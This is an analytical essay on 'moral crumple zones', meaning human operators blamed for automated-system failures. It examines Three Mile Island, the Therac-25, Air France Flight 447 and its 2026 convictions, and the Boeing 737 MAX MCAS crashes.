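# Moral crumple zones: human operators who take the blame when automated systems fail

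## What a moral crumple zone is

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure although they had limited control over it. It is usually someone, such as a pilot watching an autopilot or a technician at a control panel, whose formal job is to monitor a machine and step in when it goes wrong, whether or not they can do so in practice. The anthropologist Elish (2019) used the term in *Moral Crumple Zones*, which she had circulated in draft since 2016, to describe cases in which people misattribute responsibility in this way. She writes mainly about how the American press and official reports assign fault after accidents, and much less about legal liability.

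The term comes from the front of a car, which engineers design to crumple in a crash so that the metal absorbs the force instead of the driver. In Elish's moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the moral and legal impact when an automated system fails, which protects the technology's reputation for soundness. This also protects the people behind the technology, since, as Elish points out, "human error" generally means the operator's error and seldom the designer's.

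Writers in 2026 also apply the term to the human in the loop, a person who must approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a nurse who is assigned to check a medical chatbot and takes the blame for failing to catch a drug the chatbot should not have recommended.

### Scapegoats, responsibility gaps and many hands

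Elish holds that a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat, because the way a system is set up can push blame onto the operator without anyone intending it, whereas a scapegoat is usually chosen by someone. Her best example is the certification of autopilots. Under the American standards she cites, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as the pilot gets a specified amount of time to take over. Certification does not cover the interaction between pilot and software. If a pilot is handed the controls in an emergency, misreads the situation and crashes, the autopilot officially worked, and the pilot is the only component left that can have failed. Elish interprets the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 this way.

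The way people ordinarily judge responsibility may add to the effect. In the experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), a human and an AI system shared responsibility for failures, and people shifted that responsibility towards the human, though one might have expected them to blame the machine instead.

The responsibility gap is in one respect the opposite idea. It arises when nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm because no one had enough control or knowledge. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that we hold makers and operators responsible for machines because they can predict what the machines will do. He thought that they cannot do this, even in principle, for machines that learn, so society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with the gap. Robert Sparrow similarly argued in 2007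 that if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, neither the programmer, nor the commander, nor the machine could justly be held responsible.

A responsibility gap is a shortage of people who deserve blame, whereas a moral crumple zone is a person who gets more blame than they deserve. The two can occur together. If nobody clearly deserves the blame and the public still wants someone to answer, the nearest operator is a convenient choice. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, warns that appointing a nominal supervisor does not close the gap. He writes that effective oversight requires causal power over the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions, and that a supervisor without these ends up as the crumple zone. A moral crumple zone can also exist without a gap, because blame can fall on an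 operator when several other people clearly deserve a share of it. Philosophers who deny that autonomous systems must create a gap, as *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* does, can therefore still accept Elish's point.

That situation resembles what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the "problem of many hands" in 1996. So many people contribute to a computer system, from programmers to executives, that no individual's responsibility is clear. Nissenbaum was explaining why accountability for computers weakens, while Elish takes that as given and describes who ends up being blamed.

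### Three Mile Island and the Therac-25

Elish compares one accident in which the operators became the crumple zone with another in which they did not.

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from one of its reactors. The reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve opened to let out pressure and then jammed open, and cooling water drained through it for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island later reported that a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, not whether it had closed. The operators assumed that it had. Over 100 alarms went off early in the accident, with no way to separate the important ones from the rest. Some key indicators were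 on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged the alarms ran more than an hour behind.

Meanwhile the emergency pumps had started automatically. The operators had learned to worry about overfilling the system with water, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and part of the core melted.

Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. That summer, Time's *Human error is to blame* reported that investigators at the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission had reached much the same view of its most serious aspects. The magazine expected their report to be "some comfort to those who design and build reactors".

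The operators were partly to blame. According to the President's Commission, the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if they had left the pumps alone. They also disregarded other instruments that conflicted with the light. Elish writes that they lacked the information or authority to correct the problem, but they seem to have had the authority, since they overrode the safety system. They did lack an accurate picture of the reactor and the training to form one.

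Others had known of the danger for longer. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox, and the operators there had also interfered with the emergency pumps. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power might well uncover the core. Neither the company nor the regulator told other plants what operators should do. At Three Mile Island, an operator complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the utility changed nothing. In September 1980, GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, compared eight investigations and found that most investigators blamed a combination of equipment, training, design and procedures. By then the simpler story had been circulating for more than a year, and Elish finds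 it repeated in a 1999 television documentary.

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs one of them. In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, corrected the letter and pressed return through the remaining fields. She worked quickly because she was experienced, and a software flaw meant that fast editing could cause an overdose. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units delivered out of 202. She pressed the key to proceed, as operators normally did after such a pause. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he received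 between 16,500 and 25,000, concentrated on a spot about a centimetre across. He died five months later.

Here the press blamed the computer. Elish offers three reasons for the difference, and they hold up unevenly.

One is timing, she argues, because moral crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicised accident, while the Therac-25 story reached the public only after months of inquiry had found the manufacturer at fault. She puts the delay at nearly two years from the first overdose, but in Leveson and Turner's chronology the newspaper report she cites appeared about one year after it. Her argument still holds, because the US Food and Drug Administration had declared the machine defective seven weeks before that report.

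The cases also differ in what the operators could know. The Therac-25's console did show an error, so Elish slightly overstates the point when she says that its operators had no way of knowing about the malfunction except from patients in pain. But the reading beside the error indicated too small a dose, the manual did not explain the code, and such messages were routine. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator also had no picture or sound from the treatment room, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. At Three Mile Island the panel also misled the operators, but other readings there pointed towards the truth.

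The third reason, and probably the most important, is that the Therac-25 failed to do what its designers intended, whereas at Three Mile Island, apart from a stuck valve, the automation followed its designers' plan and the plan was bad. After a second overdose at Tyler, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, and they found out how to produce Malfunction 54 at will. The manufacturer had been telling hospitals that an overdose was impossible. Once anyone could repeat the fault, there was little left to blame on her. Few operators can hope for such a demonstration. Leveson and Turner call the Therac-25 accidents "fairly unique" in involving coding errors, since most computer-related accidents come from situations that the designers left out or handled wrongly. In those accidents there is no broken line of code to find and the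 design looks reasonable, which makes it easier to blame the operator.

### Why people supervise automation badly

A more diligent supervisor might not have coped. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic case for this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper published three decades before Elish's term appeared. She observed that designers automate whatever they can because they regard operators as unreliable, and then leave the operators the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Two of those tasks are watching the system and taking over when it fails, and people do both badly for reasons that have little to do with laziness.

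Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance which found that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Better automation leaves the operator with less to see. Automation complacency is the resulting decline in a person's watchfulness while they monitor a system that rarely fails. Keeping a log does not prevent it because, as Bainbridge notes, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process can no longer be saved.

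Automation bias, a related weakness, is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to miss what the machine does not flag. The operators at Three Mile Island who trusted a light over their other instruments are a fair example. The Therac-25's operators learned to trust their machine in much the same way, after constant alarms without anyone being hurt.

Taking over is harder still. In a handover, an automated system passes control back to a human, often with little warning. Someone who has been running a process by hand has a sense of its current state and where it is heading, but that sense takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it. An operator who has to act immediately after a handover has minimal information to act on. They are also out of practice, because manual skills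 and the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault both decay without use. Yet a handover generally means that something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than average when they are likely to have less.

Bainbridge saw a deeper difficulty when a computer makes decisions because it makes them better or faster than people do. The person monitoring it cannot check in real time whether its decisions are right, and so "has been given an impossible task". She proposed remedies, including alarms, regular simulator practice and short periods of manual control in each shift. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

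This shows that adding a nominal human supervisor may add little protection. It doesn't show that automation makes accidents more common, and Elish grants that automation has made flying much safer overall.

### How much blame is fair

The word "misattributed" is a weak point in Elish's definition. It implies that each person deserves a certain amount of blame, but she does not say how to work that out. Without such a standard, the term could excuse anyone working with an automated system. This is a practical problem because Kroll and colleagues apply the label whether or not the operator could have helped to prevent the failure, which would put helpless and negligent operators in the same category.

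The best reply is to make blame proportionate to real control, meaning the information, authority, skill and time needed to prevent the failure. Each comes in degrees, so fault can too. A person is a moral crumple zone to the extent that they receive more blame than their real control justifies. By this measure, the Tyler operator deserved almost no blame. The crew at Three Mile Island deserved some, because they had authority, time and a few instruments that contradicted their theory. But they deserved much less than they received in early headlines, and arguably less than the people who had failed to act on the warnings from Davis-Besse.

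Supervisors sometimes throw away their own control, for instance by looking at a phone. It would be odd if this reduced their blame, so blame has to be measured by the control they would have had if they had done what is reasonable to expect of someone in that job. Bainbridge's findings limit what is reasonable to expect. Blame is also not a fixed total, so an operator's guilt does not reduce the manufacturer's, even if convicting the operator often ends public interest in the manufacturer.

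Longo objects to tying responsibility to control. He argues that the usual theories assume a person who can always intervene knowingly and deliberately, and that no one in a complex system can do this. He would instead ask whether operators can recognise good reasons, respond to them within their role, and answer for their conduct over time. Part of this criticism does not apply to a proportionate standard, under which people can be partly at fault without having full control. But Longo is right that answering for something differs from deserving blame for it. An operator with almost no control may still owe investigators an honest account of what happened, and the Tyler operator's account helped to uncover the flaw.

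Applied to a particular accident, the standard comes down to five questions:

1. What could the human see? The test is what they had in front of them at the time, which may be far less than investigators pieced together later.
2. What could they do, and how much time did they have to do it?
3. Who was blamed, and by whom? A newspaper, an employer and a criminal court can all blame the same person, with very different consequences.
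4. What happened to the maker of the system, or to the institution that put the person in charge of it?
5. What did people in that role do afterwards? If blame leads them to insist on better instruments, it may prevent the next accident. If it leads them to avoid the job, or to do it with an eye to their own defence, it may not.

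## Air France Flight 447: pilots blamed, then two companies convicted

Under the US federal regulation 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of an aircraft, even when the autopilot is flying it. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) traced how courts handled autopilot accidents from the 1950s on, when autopilots became standard equipment. They found that pilots, and usually the airlines that employed them, were held responsible for an accident whether the pilot had used the autopilot, left it off, used it wrongly or acted on faulty information from it.

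One early lawsuit, Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta Corp. (1962), followed an airliner's crash into a mountain. The plaintiff argued that the crew had touched an unguarded switch and turned off the autopilot without noticing. Bendix, which made the autopilot, won because its equipment manual warned that someone could operate the switch by accident. The court thought the switch did have a kind of guard, which warned of a careless touch but didn't prevent it.

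Manufacturers sometimes lose such cases. A federal appeals court upheld a verdict against Piper Aircraft, finding enough evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned at the moment of disengagement. But a crash usually destroys the evidence, and Elish and Hwang add that electronic faults are harder to prove than mechanical ones.

Flight 447 was a French aircraft that crashed in international waters, and the criminal case went to French courts, which the US rule 14 CFR 91.3 does not bind. In May 2011, nearly two years after the crash, search teams recovered both flight recorders from wreckage 3,900 metres down. Investigators could then follow the pilots' actions almost second by second.

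### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The Airbus A330 took off from Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructs the flight. At about 2:02 a.m. Universal Time, the captain left the cockpit to rest, having implicitly put the copilot in the right-hand seat in charge. This copilot, who was flying, was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. The copilot monitoring him from the left-hand seat had 6,547.

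The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot. Three heated tubes on the outside, called Pitot probes, measured its airspeed, and ice crystals probably blocked them. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and then so did the automatic control of engine thrust. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60.

On an A330, computers translate the pilots' sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In the usual mode, "normal law", the computers also limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Normal law prevents a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. When the measured speeds became inconsistent, the computers switched to "alternate law", which only warns of a stall. The copilots therefore lost their main protection against a stall in the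 same few seconds that they received the controls. Elish describes normal law as a mode in which the autopilot overrules the pilot, but a pilot can fly by hand in either mode.

The pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees above the horizon within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed. The stall warning sounded briefly twice. At 2:10:16 the other pilot said "we've lost the speeds". He read out messages from the cockpit screen in no clear order, noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft was still climbing at about 37,000 feet. By 2:10:36 the left-hand speed display was correct again, after 29 seconds of false readings.

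At 2:10:51 the stall warning came back, and this time it sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying increased thrust and pulled the nose up again. About fifteen seconds into the warning, all three airspeed displays were working and showed 185 knots, but he kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached its highest point, about 38,000 feet, with an angle of attack of 16 degrees, and then began to fall.

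The captain came back to the cockpit at about 2:11:42. The aircraft was at roughly 35,000 feet again, with its nose still up, and was dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute. Its angle of attack had passed 40 degrees. The stall warning stopped within seconds.

The stall warning stopped because of a precaution against false alarms. The sensors that measure the angle of attack need enough air flowing past them, so the system rejects their readings when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. The stall was so deep that the measured speeds fell below that limit. At about 2:12:17 the pilot flying pushed the nose down, which was correct. The angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid and the stall warning started again. No instrument showed the pilots the angle of attack, so they could not easily tell that pushing the nose down had helped.

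The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28 with its nose 16 degrees up. The angle of attack was above 35 degrees whenever it was measurable during the descent.

Elish also simplifies what happened with the two sidesticks. Airbus computers add the two pilots' inputs together, up to the most that one stick could command, so opposite movements cancel out. Elish writes instead that the design lets only one pilot be in control at a time. A pilot can shut out the other stick by pressing a priority button, and the copilot on the left did take priority at 2:11:37, but his colleague took it back almost immediately. Elish also describes one copilot pushing forward while the other pulled back, a little over a minute after the change of control law. The BEA's history of the flight first mentions simultaneous inputs at about 2:13:47, when the aircraft was below 10,000 feet and probably could not be saved. Elish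 is right that the sticks gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing.

### An autopilot that officially worked

The BEA says that its investigations are not meant to apportion blame, and it made 41 safety recommendations to authorities in several countries. But its summary lists six events that led to the accident. The first is the loss of valid airspeeds, and the other five all concern what the crew did or failed to do. American news outlets led with the pilots. CNN's headline was that they had "failed to react swiftly". CNN reported only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew the probes were icing, and that replacement had begun but had not reached this aircraft.

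Elish attributes this emphasis to certification standards. She argues that they cover only whether the autopilot hands over properly, so after that only the pilot can officially fail. Under the American guidance she relies on, the design must allow for the pilot to take three seconds to act after recognising a malfunction in a climb, cruise or descent, and one second during manoeuvres and the approach to landing. Elish and Hwang knew of no study that supported either figure. On Flight 447 the autopilot lost the speed data it needed and disconnected, as its designers intended. The accident then arose from how the crew and the aircraft's systems responded to each other.

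The guidance covers small aircraft, so it illustrates the regulators' approach but isn't the standard the A330 had to meet. A larger problem with the argument is that certification doesn't determine who is to blame. Journalists and judges can ask whether the alarms made sense or whether the airline had trained its crews, and in this case judges eventually did. The argument works better as an explanation of why people are so quick to cite "pilot error" after a crash.

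### What the crew could have done

The pilots had more than four minutes and a known remedy, which is the obvious objection to calling them a moral crumple zone. Elish largely accepts this objection, writing that they "should have had enough knowledge and time" to recover and that lowering the nose in a stall is a fundamental principle of flying.

The recorder data partly support the objection. For more than half a minute, the pilot flying had three matching airspeed readings and a continuous stall warning, but he still held the nose up. The airline's stall procedure dated from December 1999. All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous training season. They had also trained in the degraded control modes, whereas nobody had told the pilots in the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, about the system that took them by surprise.

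The crew had less than four minutes in which they could have saved the aircraft. Experts in the later criminal case thought it was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, which it passed on the way down about 100 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Recovery may have been possible for some time after that, but by then the stall warning stopped when the stall deepened and sounded when it eased. For much of the time when recovery was possible, the crew's instruments also showed false or conflicting speeds.

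The pilots also had little recorded practice with stalls at cruising height. The copilots' stall exercises covered handling in a degraded control mode and, for the pilot flying, recognising and countering the approach to a stall. According to the training records, only the captain had practised a stall in level flight at cruising height, while training on an older Airbus, the A300, around 1990, and he was out of the cockpit when the aircraft stalled.

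Pulling back on the stick also has some plausible explanations. The BEA noted that pilots regard flying too fast as a serious danger and learn about it in theory without experiencing it in training, although drag makes extreme overspeed very unlikely in a modern airliner. A pilot who has lost the speed readings and fears overspeed may well raise the nose. In normal law, the flight-control mode A330 pilots use almost all the time, pulling back cannot stall the aircraft.

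The captain left to rest as the aircraft was about to cross a belt of tropical storms, without clearly resolving his colleague's worries about it. Waiting until they had crossed it would have delayed his rest by only about fifteen minutes. The BEA questioned the timing but found it understandable, because most of the airline's captains rested during the same period.

The copilots deserve part of the blame if it is assigned according to actual control. They had full authority over the aircraft, and for a short but important period they had enough information to see that they should lower the nose. But they lacked practice, in addition to the loss of skill that comes with automation, and other people controlled their training.

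### From acquittal to conviction

None of the pilots survived, and the criminal case was against the airline and the manufacturer. According to a chronology published by the Paris Court of Appeal (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), investigating judges dismissed the case in August 2019. A chamber of the appeal court sent it to trial in May 2021, and the trial court acquitted both companies on 17 April 2023. The trial judges found errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

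Prosecutors appealed ten days later. On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum €225,000. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", as quoted in AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026).

The judges set out their reasons in a list of faults, the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026). They found four by Airbus:

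- It did not add a general message to the cockpit screen explaining the origin of the failure within the first seconds, although earlier incidents had already affected all three probes.
- It had not introduced a procedure for recovering from a stall before the accident.
- It rated the failure of the probes as "major" when it should have rated it "hazardous". The higher rating would have allowed the authorities to ground the aircraft.
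- It delayed telling airlines what it knew about the icing of the probes.

Air France had failed to train crews for the situation that arose on Flight 447. It had also taken too little notice of its pilots' reports of repeated icing incidents in 2008 and 2009.

The third finding against Airbus bears on Elish's certification argument. European certification guidance reserves "hazardous" for failures with severe effects, such as overloading a crew so much that they cannot be relied on to do their tasks accurately. A certification process that uses this category therefore considers how people will cope when equipment fails. In the court's view, the process could account for the problem, but Airbus put it in the wrong category.

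The court found that each of the companies' faults had contributed in an "indirect but certain" way to creating the situation in which the deaths occurred. Under French law, an individual who indirectly causes a death can be convicted only for a serious fault, but ordinary negligence is enough to convict a company. The judges reasoned that better information and training would have enabled the crew to react correctly, so the pilots' mistakes resulted from the companies' negligence and did not break the causal chain between that negligence and the crash. The court fully rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' faults alone caused the accident, saying the evidence did not support it.

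The court's reasoning depends on the pilots having reacted wrongly, since otherwise better training would have changed nothing. "Solely and entirely responsible" is therefore a finding about who must answer for the deaths, and it is overstated as a description of what happened in the cockpit.

A screen message explaining the failure might have helped the crew find the right procedure, but one copilot announced the loss of the speed readings just eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The finding that crews had not been prepared for a stall at high altitude is more convincing, since nobody identified the stall for nearly four minutes of the recordings. The earlier icing incidents can be used by either side, because other crews survived them but their reports gave both companies a warning.

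Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, which reviews only points of law. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), a statement issued on the day of the judgment, Airbus objected that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' position at the first trial. Air France, quoted in RTTNews' *French court rules Air France and Airbus guilty in 2009 plane crash*, said earlier proceedings had twice rejected its criminal liability. No ruling from the Court of Cassation had been reported by early December 2026, so the convictions are not yet final.

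### What the reversal changes

The conviction counts against any claim that blame placed on an operator stays there. Elish's claim is narrower and mainly concerns public perception soon after an accident. The case supports that claim, because reports that the pilots had failed to react appeared in July 2012, almost fourteen years before the companies were convicted.

The two fines were also small, totaling less than €2,000 for each person who died. AFP called them symbolic but expected the ruling to significantly damage the companies' reputations.

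The pilots had help that few blamed operators can expect. Their flight recorders survived at the bottom of the Atlantic, and they were backed by the main French pilots' union, the SNPL, which had been a civil party to the case since the investigation opened. In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the union welcomed the judgment and said that placing the responsibility on the pilots alone was unacceptable.

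Air France changed its equipment and crew training before the BEA published its final report in 2012, without waiting for the courts to rule. The early emphasis on pilot error did not prevent those improvements, although it may have reduced the pressure on the companies to explain why they had not come sooner.

The judgment's implications for a pilot who survived such a crash are less clear, because the court never had to decide whether to convict one. It could treat the crew's errors as a consequence of poor training without asking whether a particular person should go to prison for them. A surviving copilot would have been waiting for a verdict since 2009, though he might have benefited from the same reasoning and from the stricter test for individuals.

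## The Boeing 737 MAX: pilots expected to correct a system they had not been told about

When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, hardly any of the pilots flying that model had heard of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software that had pushed the plane's nose down. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later. The two accidents killed 346 people.

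### What MCAS did, and why the manual left it out

The MAX entered service in 2017 as the latest version of an airliner from the 1960s, with larger engines. In early tests, Boeing found that the new engines tended to raise the nose when the angle of attack was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle of attack stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

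The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly. In June 2016 a Boeing employee asked what would happen if the sensor was wrong, and a colleague assured him that MCAS would shut down immediately.

This exchange appears in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The report also explains why pilots knew so little. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots who already flew the older 737. Minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting record the concern that presenting MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact", so the employees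 planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system.

In March 2016 two senior managers, Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Within hours Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

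### The pilot as a safety barrier

A manufacturer must rate the severity of each possible failure, and the rating determines how much protection the design, procedures and training must provide. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". It based this rating on the assumption that pilots would easily recognise the stabiliser's movement and act immediately to correct it. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would follow the "runaway stabiliser" procedure by switching off electrical power to the stabiliser with two cutout switches and turning a wheel by hand.

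FAA guidance allowed these assumptions. The NTSB quotes the word "immediate" but gives no time, while the House committee reports that federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result, although no rule required it to.

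Boeing also tested the hazard in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms the sensor would set off.

Counting on the pilot in this way made the design look safer than it was and made it easier to blame the crew, as Elish describes for autopilots.

### Three flights with the same fault

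On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly fitted, refurbished left sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the entire flight. MCAS pushed the nose down several times before the captain used the cutout switches. He restored the power, but the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the power again. The crew used the hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

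A third pilot travelling in the cockpit had recognised the problem and told the other two what to do. In the maintenance log, the captain reported warnings about speed and altitude, but not the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches.

Another crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta the next day as Flight 610. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. The first officer had to ask air traffic control how high they were. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds. They corrected it with the switches on the control wheel, and five seconds later MCAS lowered the nose again.

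The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few of these movements, which they only partly corrected. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

Eight days later, Boeing sent pilots a bulletin that described the symptoms and referred them to the runaway stabiliser procedure. Neither the bulletin nor the FAA directive that followed mentioned MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from its draft, and later said that an unfamiliar term might have confused pilots in an emergency. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for information. In January 2019, Boeing was still proposing that pilots learn about MCAS only from written material.

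The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 therefore had more information when they left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one's. The stick shaker and other warnings started. Once the flaps were retracted, MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds, and the captain partly corrected it. He fully countered a second push, but the aircraft was still set to fly nose-down. The crew discussed the cutout switches and, judging by the flight data, used them.

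This stopped MCAS but left the pilots pulling hard on the control column to keep the aircraft level. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the first officer tried the hand wheel and said that it was not working. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and high speed makes the wheel harder to turn. The data show two brief electric adjustments about 32 seconds before impact, so the power was probably back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later. The flight had lasted six minutes, and all 157 people on board died.

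### The case against the crews

Koenig and Krisher reported for the Associated Press, in *Safety board*, that Boeing's position was that the pilots should have diagnosed the problem quickly and followed a longstanding procedure. In April 2019 the business magazine Inc. reported that Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had partly blamed the crews for not "completely" following procedures. Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House transportation committee, argued at a hearing in May that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. That September the writer and pilot William Langewiesche made the fullest case against the crews in The New York Times Magazine, describing both crashes as failures of basic airmanship.

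The best evidence for those who blame the pilots is the flight to Jakarta, whose crew survived the same fault without knowing what MCAS was. Pilots could use the cutout switches without knowing the cause, and they had been trained in the procedure. The Flight 610 crew also had more than four seconds, since they countered MCAS for several minutes. The Ethiopian crew had the FAA's directive, which told pilots that once they had cut the power, they should leave it off for the rest of the flight.

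But the flight to Jakarta is weaker evidence than it looks, because that crew had a third pilot who was free to watch and think while the others struggled with the controls. The crew also didn't react immediately, and the NTSB found that the responses on all three flights differed from what Boeing had assumed. Two of the three crews could not save their aircraft from a single faulty sensor, so crew skill is a poor safeguard against that failure.

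The fault was also harder to recognise than the name "runaway stabiliser" suggests. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a runaway by the stabiliser's continuous movement, but MCAS stopped and started. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House committee that the signs differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway and that this slowed the diagnosis. An alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80 percent of the MAX fleet, and Boeing had known this since 2017.

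As for foreign training, both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s and the Ethiopian captain had over 5,500, but the Ethiopian first officer had only 207. Dan Carey, then president of the American Airlines pilots' union, called the claim about American pilots "presumptuous and not supported by fact".

The Lion Air pilots deserve only a little of the blame if they are judged by how much control they really had. They had authority and some time, but Boeing had kept from them the information they needed to understand what they saw. The Ethiopian crew knew more and made identifiable mistakes, including leaving the thrust high. But they also tried the official remedy, which left them with an aircraft they could barely hold level.

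### What the safety board asked for

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. Its main finding was that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' reactions. It cited research showing that competing alarms can use up a person's attention and delay the right response. It also compared the two crews' difficulties with those of the crew on Air France Flight 447.

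The board wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking every likely alert into account, and to change the design, procedures or training wherever pilots might not react as expected. It asked for the same review of other American airliners, because their makers could have relied on similar assumptions. It also called for tested ways to predict how pilots respond, and for cockpit systems that show which action is most urgent.

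The NTSB report criticised a certification process that had treated an optimistic guess about human behaviour as a safeguard. The NTSB chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions, so these recommendations don't clear the crews.

### How the blame moved to Boeing

Indonesia's final report on Flight 610, published in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarised it as finding that Boeing had set the events in motion. AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) reported that the investigators also criticised the crew's performance, teamwork and training, and the airline's maintenance. Yet The Phnom Penh Post quoted the head of the Indonesian agency as saying, "Everything points back to the manufacturer". Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributed the second crash to MCAS. The NTSB and its French counterpart,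 the BEA, objected that the report had neglected the crew's performance.

The House committee accused Boeing and the FAA of overemphasising the pilots' role and playing down the design. Republican members called the committee's report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report also found that a draft FAA review had judged Boeing's handling of MCAS compliant with the regulations, much as the autopilot on Flight 447 had officially worked.

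In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA about MCAS, but not with causing the deaths. Under an agreement to defer prosecution, Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. Most of the money was compensation for airlines.

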